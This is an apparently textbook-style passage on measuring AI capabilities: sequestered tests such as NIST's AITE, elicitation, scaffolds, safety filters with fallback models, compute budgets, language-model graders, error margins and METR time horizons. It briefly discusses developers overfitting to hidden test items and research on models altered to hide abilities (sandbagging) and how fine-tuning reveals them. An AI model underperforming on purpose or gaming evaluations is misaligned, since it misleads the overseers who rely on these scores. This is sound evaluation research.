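Writing new items avoids that problem but takes a lot of expert time. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. Scale built it with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale held the data out so that no model would have seen it. The best of roughly 30 models got about 67% right.

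Scores reveal information about a test even when its items are secret. A developer who submits many versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best gradually fits the model to the hidden items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, from the same textbook, describes a defence called the Ladder algorithm, which publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Most submissions then reveal almost nothing about the hidden items, but small real improvements also go unreported.

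Some benchmarks replace their items regularly, so leaked items stop being useful. Developers can still learn what kind of question to expect. If a mathematics test always uses mostly competition problems, a developer can train a model on similar problems even though the test items are new.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with private test sets saturated about as much as public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, too few to tell whether privacy reduces saturation. Keeping a test set private can't prevent saturation that comes from real improvement.

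### NIST's sequestered tests

In sequestered testing, the developer submits a model to be tested on items the developer never sees. NIST announced a programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 27 July 2026. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the agreement and rules. Models must work with NIST's software interface, and NIST tests submissions in the order they arrive (NIST, 2026).

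According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, other participants act as data providers. Each contributes a meaningful task and an original dataset that others can't access, and gets back measurements of how leading models perform on the task. NIST protects both models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified. It publishes every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the system.

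AITE began with three image tests, which use material prepared in April 2026:

- **Quantum dot control (641 images).** Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. The model sees part of a measurement and gives the probabilities that it shows no dot, one dot or two. As NIST (2026) explains, an algorithm produced the reference labels and four experts checked them.
- **Human genome variant curation (10,000 images).** The model sees a picture of DNA sequencing data with a list of supposed variants, and decides whether the whole list is correct. NIST chose difficult regions of the genome, so the error rate doesn't apply to the genome as a whole.
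- **Public safety events (3,000 sets of three video frames).** The model decides whether the frames show evidence of an event. The videos are scripted, and NIST had people watch and label them.

In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one system, "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests. The last column gives the score for an answer that ignores the images, derived from the scoring formulas.

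| Test | Measure | Result (95% interval) | Ignoring the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | 0.22 at most |
| Genome variants | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety | Weighted cost | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) | 1.00 |

On two of the tests, the model did worse than it would have done without looking. On the quantum dots, this may be due to overconfidence, because a model that was always certain would score 0.27 if it were right about 60% of the time, which is well above chance. Overconfidence can't explain the genome result in this way.

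The public safety result is much better, but it depends on an unusual weighting. The formula counts a false alarm 20 times as much as a miss and assumes that events make up 1% of cases. One false alarm would have added at least 0.66 to the weighted error, so the model must have raised none, and it missed about 7% of the events. A city more worried about missed emergencies would weight the errors differently.

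NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns against expecting models to perform similarly on new data and tasks. The agency eventually wants hundreds of tests, but the first phase will add only a very limited number of tests and models. The road map gives no dates for later phases. The programme also depends on companies agreeing to hand over their models and have the scores published.

### Letting others check the items

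People found the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because its items were public. Besides OpenAI's audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes an account by an outsider who checked the whole set, found 15–24% of it unsolvable, and got no reply after reporting this to the project. If the items had been secret, the 80.3% score would have been much harder to question. AITE publishes its tasks, formulas and labelling methods, so anyone can object to how it weights false alarms, but outsiders can't find wrong labels in images they never see.

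Stanford AIMS Lab proposes publishing a precise definition of the ability and some practice tests, while keeping the real test items and the process that generates them private. If a model does well on the practice tests but worse than predicted on the private test, its developer has probably trained it for the practice tests. The lab calls this design aspirational. The design also wouldn't reveal faulty items in the private test.

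Publishing a random sample of the real items would help with that. If a builder released 100 of 700 items and outsiders found 30 of them broken, they could infer that roughly 20–40% of the hidden items were broken too. The builder could also test models trained after the release on both parts. Because the split was random, the two parts should be about equally difficult, and a much higher score on the published items would point to contamination. But the builder would have to write replacements for the published items, and developers would learn something about what the hidden ones are like.

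## Drawing out what the model can do

Even a well-built test that no model has seen can understate what a model can do. Suppose an agent fails to repair the calendar program because its scaffold stops every run after ten commands. A firm that plans to use the same scaffold has learned what it needs, but a regulator has learned very little about whether the model can repair such bugs at all. If the agent had succeeded without cheating or remembering the answer, the regulator would know that the model can do the job under at least one set of conditions. But a claim that the model can't do the job covers every setup a user might reasonably try, including ones the evaluator never thought of.

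Elicitation means adjusting the instructions, tools and computing budget until a model shows the ability under test. A model that deliberately underperforms is a separate problem. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a 2025 post from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), good elicitation can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing in training. In 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledged that the institute was far from being able to claim that its tests showed the full extent of a model's ability.

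### Settings that change the score

The wording of the instructions now matters less than it did, at least on simple tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI reports running gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and sampling settings, but repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much.

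For agents, the tools and scaffold matter more. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger gap from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On a 50-item version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% with a scaffold designed for bug repair and 34% with a general-purpose one.

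Scores tend to differ less between scaffolds designed for coding. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model, and only the largest was distinguishable from chance. Tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three open models in three scaffolds, also found that the scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. A decent coding scaffold is therefore unlikely to hide a coding ability altogether, but a badly suited one can halve the score.

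Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. The International Network advises that more effort generally improves results, especially in advanced mathematics, but costs more. Past a certain point, more reasoning can stop helping. One AISI team capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, reportedly peaks there.

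Further training, or fine-tuning, can bring out abilities that prompting can't. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) tested elicitation methods on models altered to hide an ability. Prompting brought the ability back on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a code-writing task. The results of fine-tuning are harder to interpret, because enough of it will teach a model something new. An evaluator could check for this by giving the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the ability.

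### Refusals and faulty serving

Safeguards can change a score more than any of these settings. Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with filters that screen prompts about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, but the testing firm had let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions Fable 5 refused. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th.

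Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how one test can produce several different scores. On SRE Bench, filters blocked Fable 5.1 on 195 of the 262 tasks, and a fallback model helped with those. The combined score was 22.90%, or 60 tasks. Fable 5.1 solved 28 tasks without help, which is 10.69% of the full benchmark if the tasks with help count as failures, or 42% of the 67 tasks it did alone. The 42% isn't a fair estimate of its ability on the whole benchmark, because the filters determined which tasks it did alone, and the blocked ones may have been harder.

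A customer needs the score with safeguards on, including any fallback they would use, but someone judging how dangerous the underlying model is needs the score with safeguards off, because users may get around the filters. The two scores can differ a lot. Anthropic reports that on cyber tasks Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5, without the filters, scores far higher.

Evaluators can also miss a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, the older model took over automatically, and the switch was recorded only in a separate log entry. The software company LatchBio found that on most of its biology benchmarks, Fable 5.1 usually refused after starting the analysis, typically after running four commands. An evaluator who saw only the final score could mistake such a refusal for a failed attempt.

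Sometimes a model scores low because of the company running it. Many firms offer the same open model, and some save money through quantisation, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120B and found a gap of 9.5 points between the best and worst on AIME 2025. That test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about three problems and may be partly luck. Epoch AI found more obvious faults, including answers cut off early and one service that gave the same result at low, medium and high effort because it ignored the reasoning setting. It also cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one. The International Network advises evaluators to run a few items first and investigate if the results are far from the developer's published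 scores.

### How much computing to allow

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Inference scaling is the gain in performance from letting a model use more computing while it works on a task. Each organisation ran models released up to and including November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, AISI also gave its agents a tool that compressed the earlier part of the run.

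Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones and could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. An average AISI run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and none reached $60. The main expense is running many tasks several times each.

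AISI had enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate any one success rate precisely. It also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model. The post's example of a model going from 5% success at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million is hypothetical.

AISI's July follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, estimated time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. For the strongest models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. Progress in the field also looks faster at the higher budget, where the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper. If the success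 rate is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats the score as a lower bound.

Outside cybersecurity, the gains depend heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks with budgets well above the usual. Each run allowed up to 999 submissions, and on most of the benchmarks one correct submission was enough.

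| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end, tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

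The gains on the two coding benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. In AISI's follow-up, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. The broken items in SWE-Bench Pro may also limit its gain, because the models were already solving about 67% of the benchmark. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, models had little way of checking their answers, and AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can test its own work.

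Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from feedback that users wouldn't normally have. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A programmer can often provide such feedback by running the code, but someone asking an open research question usually can't.

### Tuning on some items and reporting on others

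Elicitation involves trial and error, which can inflate a score if the evaluator experiments on the same items used for the final result. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, each solving 60% of tasks on average. On a 100-item test, chance typically moves each score up or down by about 5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 69%. An evaluator who reports that best score overstates performance by about 9 points through selection alone, because the same prompt would average about 60% on new items. In practice the prompts are tested on the same items, so their scores tend to move together and the inflation is usually smaller.

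Reading failed transcripts can also lead evaluators to tailor the prompt to the test items. An evaluator who sees the agent overlook a configuration file in three items may add a line telling it to look there. That advice may help on other tasks too, or only on those three, and rerunning the three can't show which.

The International Network's July 2026 guidance therefore recommends splitting the items into three sets with no overlap:

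- **Exploratory set (2–5 items).** The evaluator reads the outputs by hand, looking for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and serving faults.
- **Tuning set (about 70–80% of items).** The evaluator tries different prompts, tools and settings, and records every change, including the ones that didn't work.
- **Evaluation set (about 20–30% of items).** The evaluator doesn't look at these during tuning and uses them only for the final reported result.

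With 200 items, that could mean 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the result. Using only 50 items makes the result less precise. A score of 60% on 50 items has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with about 7 on all 200. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more, so a benchmark with 10,000 items doesn't need 7,000 for tuning.

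### What makes a comparison fair

Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and testing leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. A standard scaffold keeps evaluators from putting more work into a favourite model, but it may still suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues consider a single fixed scaffold one valid design if the evaluator discloses it. The alternative is to run every model in several scaffolds and report how much of the variation comes from each.

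Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of benchmark rankings in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, using 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly stable ranking, rankings of complete systems (model plus scaffold) scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the model figure by at most about 0.10, because the runs cover too few scaffolds. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose between products even when it is a poor guide to which model is better.

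When comparing the most each model can do, it is fairer to spend equal effort tuning each model than to use identical settings. The evaluator could give each model the same tuning items and the same number of hours and trial runs, then let the settings differ. Equal effort still favours models the evaluator already knows well, and there may be too little time before a release to tune any model properly.

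A single pair of scores can mislead when budgets differ. Suppose model A solves 50% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 55% with 10 million, while model B solves 40% and 70% with the same budgets. A is better at the smaller budget and B at the larger one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range, which means rerunning last year's model at this year's budgets.

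Two models given the same number of tokens may cost different amounts to run, because token prices differ. A buyer can compare them using Irregular's measure, cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. An agent that costs $2 a run and succeeds 40% of the time costs $5 per success, while one that costs $9 and succeeds 60% of the time costs $15. As the budget grows, cost per success usually falls and then rises. AISI suggests using the budget where it is lowest to measure capability without overspending. That budget works for a buyer, but it is too low for ruling out a dangerous ability, because a well-funded attacker might pay much more for one success.

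### Whether heavy elicitation tests the evaluator

After weeks of tuning, the score sometimes reflects the evaluator's skill as much as the model's. If an expert writes the solution strategy into the instructions, the model may do little more than carry it out. Running an older model in the same setup helps separate the expert's contribution from the model's. If the older model also does well, the expert's instructions probably account for much of the result.

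The larger budgets in AISI's experiments are harder to dismiss this way. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods that work on any benchmark and gave every model the same token limit within each benchmark. A user could get much of the same benefit by paying for a longer run.

An evaluator judging the potential for misuse should bring some skill to the test, because real users have skill too. AISI adjusts its elicitation to the person it is modelling. To represent a beginner, an evaluator can use prompts from recorded sessions with beginners. To represent a skilled and well-funded group, the evaluator needs specialised tools and a large budget. A model might not help the beginner at all but help the group a great deal, so an evaluator who reports that a model "can't" do something should also say who was trying, and with what tools and budget.

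## Scoring answers and stating the uncertainty

After giving a model a fair chance to show an ability, the evaluator has to score its answers and estimate how much of the total score is due to chance. According to the Stanford University textbook, scores often vary more between annotators and between prompts than between the models being compared.

### Programs, people and language models as graders

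A grading program is cheap to run and scores the same answer the same way every time, so it also repeats its mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly loses the mark, and rerunning the test won't reveal the problem. On the airline part of τ-bench, 24 of the original 50 tasks had errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept only the other 26, and accuracy rose for the agents they tested. Sometimes people have to correct the program's scores. Princeton University's *HAL* page reports that the leaderboard's maintainers declared CORE-Bench solved after they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a better scaffold and fixed a few grading errors by hand.

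People can mark answers that no program could check, such as legal opinions, but two qualified people often disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa tends to be lower for more open questions. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people marked 400 short answers against a reference answer and reached 0.95. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers reached 0.82. For *RECITE* (2026), agreement between experts judging revised eligibility criteria ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, on a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses.

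A language model marks answers about as well as people do on easy material. On the 400 short answers, the model's kappa with the two annotators was 0.97 and 0.93. On the Brazilian exams it was 0.69 and 0.64, and the grader usually erred by giving marks that the reviewers withheld. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, the grader was too strict and failed some answers that were correct but lacked detail.

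*BLUEX v2* treats grading too leniently as better than grading too strictly in a benchmark meant for ranking. That is reasonable if the grader is equally lenient with every model, but it doesn't help anyone who has to apply a pass mark.

How the grader is asked to mark also matters. In *RECITE*, when GPT-4o gave marks from 0 to 4, its agreement with the experts was 0.69, within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. When it had to give a yes-or-no verdict, agreement fell to 0.29, and that estimate was very uncertain.

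### Checking a language-model grader against people

The International Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare automated marks with human judgement on a representative sample. A sample is representative only if its answers are like those the grader will mark, as a study of German legal reasoning shows.

*BenGER* (2026) compared marks from GPT-5.4-mini with those of blind human reviewers. Their average marks differed by only 0.01 raw points, so the model was neither strict nor lenient overall. But its marks for individual solutions were off by an average of 10.8 raw points, and its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. *BenGER* also applied a stricter test of whether the model could replace a human grader, using one expert's marks as the reference. The model passed this test on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written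 by language models. Its correlation with human marks for whether the legal result was correct also fell, from 0.76 on human solutions to 0.62 on model-written ones. Capability evaluations consist entirely of model-written answers, so checking this grader on human exam scripts would have made it seem more suitable for them than it is.

A second language model can't replace the human sample. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small, older language models as graders. Their scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Both scored answers too high, by about 23 and 10 points.

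An evaluator who knows how often a grader errs can correct for it. *Beyond Case Law* gives the necessary figures, as shares of all the answers checked:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People accepted 72.0% of the answers and the grader accepted 62.1%. The two agreed on 88.3%. At those acceptance rates, chance alone would have produced 55.3% agreement, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553), or 0.74.

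The grader's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, is 61.2 ÷ 72.0, or 85%. Its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 27.1 ÷ 28.0, or 97%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these two rates to correct a raw score. If the true accuracy is θ, then on average

raw score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

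θ = (raw score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With this grader, a raw score of 70% on a new set of answers becomes 0.67 ÷ 0.82, or about 82%. The two rates are estimated from a limited number of human marks, so the confidence interval has to include the sampling error in those marks as well as in the test.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against correcting every model's score with the same grader error rates without a good reason. Suppose models A and B both have a true accuracy of 80%, but B writes fuller answers, and the grader accepts 90% of B's correct answers and only 85% of A's. Correcting both scores with A's rates puts A at 80% and B at 85%, although the difference comes entirely from the grader. Close comparisons therefore need a separate human-marked sample for each model.

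### The margin of error on one score

Even with perfect marking, a score depends on which questions the test happens to include. If a model gets a share p of n independently drawn questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far the score would typically move with a different draw of n questions. For a model that gets 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, it is

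√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.6 points, either side of the score, so it runs from 74.4% to 85.6%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

*HiBayES* (2025) criticises reporting a figure such as 82% without saying whether the model has passed an 80% safety threshold or is only within the margin of error. On 198 questions, the interval around 82% reaches down to about 77%, so the score doesn't establish whether the model has passed.

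The interval also covers only chance. A wrong answer key or a generous grader moves the score without making the interval any wider.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A gets 159 of the 198 questions right and model B gets 150, a lead of 4.5 percentage points. If an evaluator treats the two scores as separate samples, the difference has a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95% interval from about −4 to 13, so A's lead could easily be luck.

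But much of that uncertainty is about whether the test drew easy or hard questions, and both models answered the same ones. As Hardy and colleagues note, difficulty that affects all systems equally cancels out when they take the same tasks. A paired analysis makes use of this by counting the questions on which the models differ. If A alone is right on 12 questions and B alone on 3, the standard error of the difference is

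√(12 + 3 − (12 − 3)² ÷ 198) ÷ 198 ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

The interval now runs from 0.8 to 8.3 points, so luck is a much less likely explanation. If A alone had been right on 27 questions and B alone on 18, A's lead would still be nine questions, but the interval would run from −2 to 11. The total scores would be the same in both cases, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish results question by question.

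If a benchmark happens to suit one model's particular strengths, the evaluator needs more varied tasks, because pairing doesn't correct for this. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks, instead of drawing them all from one, would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

### NIST AI 800-3: which accuracy, and how certain

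In February 2026 NIST published a report on these statistics, AI 800-3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, on the wider population of questions. It shows that each needs its own margin of error.

The difference comes from two sources of variation. A model finds some questions harder than others, and it may also answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Call the variance of its success rate between questions B, and the average variance within a question W. With n questions and k runs of each, the squared standard errors are

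- benchmark accuracy: W/(nk)
- generalised accuracy: B/n + W/(nk)

Extra runs reduce only the part that contains W. Suppose two models each average 80% on 198 questions with five runs per question. The first solves the same 80% of questions every time, so its benchmark accuracy is known exactly, but its generalised accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points however often the evaluator repeats the test. The second has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and its standard error is 1.3 points for both kinds of accuracy. Real models fall in between. An evaluator who treated the 990 runs as 990 separate questions would report 1.3 points for both models, less than half the correct figure for the first model's generalised accuracy.

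NIST's *New Report* finds that the usual formula, applied to each question's average score, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Generalised accuracy is the relevant measure for anyone choosing between them for new work.

Keller and colleagues propose analysing results with a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM, a method that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version,

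log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. This is close to the formula in item response theory. The GLMM treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve together with the abilities. Analysing all the results together often gives narrower intervals from the same data.

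Modeling individual items instead of averaging them can make a comparison much more precise. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. With results averaged for each paper, the gap in factual correctness between the top-rated human reviewer and GPT-5.2 had a p-value of 0.046, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur 4.6% of the time if there were no real difference. A mixed model of the individual review items put the p-value below 0.001.

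In return, the evaluator has to accept more assumptions. In the simple version above, a question that is harder for one model has to be harder for all of them. The difficulties also have to follow the bell curve, which they wouldn't if half the questions were trivial and half nearly impossible. NIST points out that a GLMM provides some ways to check its assumptions.

NIST tried the approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA Diamond, the GLMM's estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to the simple averages, with narrower intervals. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. But on the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question and their accuracy varied more between questions.

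The GPQA question writers labelled each question by difficulty, but these labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models. The median difficulty for models was nearly the same for questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level. Different things may be hard for people and models, or the labels may be poor guides even for people. An evaluator who sorts tasks by expected difficulty, as in the junior-programmer example, should check the ratings against actual results before relying on them.

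### One success in five tries, or five out of five

An evaluator who runs a task several times must also choose how to combine the results. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing a task on each independent try. The chance of at least one success in five tries, called pass@5, is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The chance of five successes in five tries, called pass^5, is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%.

| Figure | Value | Decision it suits |
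|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five | 99.8% | Whether someone who can retry, and can recognise a success, could get the task done. This includes most judgements about misuse. |
| Average success per try | 70% | How much work to expect from an agent whose output a person always checks. |
| Five successes out of five | 16.8% | Whether to let the agent handle the task repeatedly with nobody checking. |

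A developer that advertises the first figure to a buyer who needs the third is misleading them, even if every number is correct.

A benchmark average alone isn't enough to calculate the first and third figures. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 70% on all three measures. An agent with a 70% chance of solving each task has the values in the table. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) stresses that a firm can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because it could fail any of them.

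Rare successes are hard to find with a few runs. A model with a 5% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row 77% of the time, but has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 80 tries. An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability would badly misjudge such a task after five failures. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) avoids running every task 80 times by estimating how success rates are spread across the whole benchmark, using a flexible family of curves called beta mixtures. With five trials per task, its estimates closely followed the results from 80. The method helps with benchmark totals, but five failures on a single task are still weak evidence about that task.

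### Consistency and average accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require tools such as web browsing. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where possible.

Rabanser and colleagues measured the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and then averaged over tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. They found low consistency across all the models, and many agents failed on some runs of tasks they could solve on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

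Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* page lists one agent with 20.0% accuracy and a consistency of 0.72, and another with 74.7% accuracy and a consistency of 0.64. The measure gives full credit for failing every time, so the first agent's higher score doesn't mean it is more dependable. The lowest possible score is 0.36 at 20.0% accuracy and 0.24 at 74.7%. If we rescale the scores so that 0 is the lowest possible at each agent's accuracy and 1 is the highest, the two agents score 0.56 and 0.52. The more accurate agent is about as consistent as the other, which is disappointing given how much more it can do.

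The study also combined consistency, robustness to disruptions, and how well agents judged their own success into an overall reliability score. Over two years of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Most agents coped well with tool failures, but some did markedly worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying the tasks they had got right, so a firm couldn't use the ratings to decide which cases to send to a person.

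These findings come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the newest model tested dates from May 2026. They are good evidence that reliability had not risen as much as accuracy by then. Someone deciding whether to deploy a later model would need to repeat the test on it.

A sufficiently accurate agent would also be consistent, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. But Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before this was true, and they don't think agents built on language models are on track to get there. Today's benchmarks would also be too small to prove that an agent had reached that level. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 randomly drawn tasks without a failure, and GAIA has 165 tasks.

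## Placing models on a common scale

A benchmark score can only be compared with other scores on the same benchmark, and a benchmark stops measuring progress once models get close to its maximum score. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. By 2025, GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the score. MMLU therefore can't measure progress since GPT-4.1. GPT-3 would fail nearly every item on the harder tests that replaced MMLU, so they can't be used to measure progress since GPT-3.

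Averaging scores from several benchmarks doesn't help much. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, while model B takes only the easy test and scores 85%. B has the higher average, although A beat it on the only test they both took. Evaluators avoid this problem by estimating how hard each task or benchmark is and placing the models on the same scale as the tasks.

### METR's time horizon

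METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four is rated at two hours. When there is no reliable human time for a task, experts estimate one.

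The version of the suite that METR used until late 2026 had 228 tasks: 66 that take seconds, 157 longer software tasks and five machine learning research problems. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR combined three test sets because no single one was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Each model attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest:

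p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the task length at which p is 50%. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The resulting h is the model's time horizon.

A model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length has a 23% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task. The task is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the exponent is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.2). For an 80% chance, the task has to be ln 4 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, which is about 24 minutes.

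| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

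### How the scale ran out

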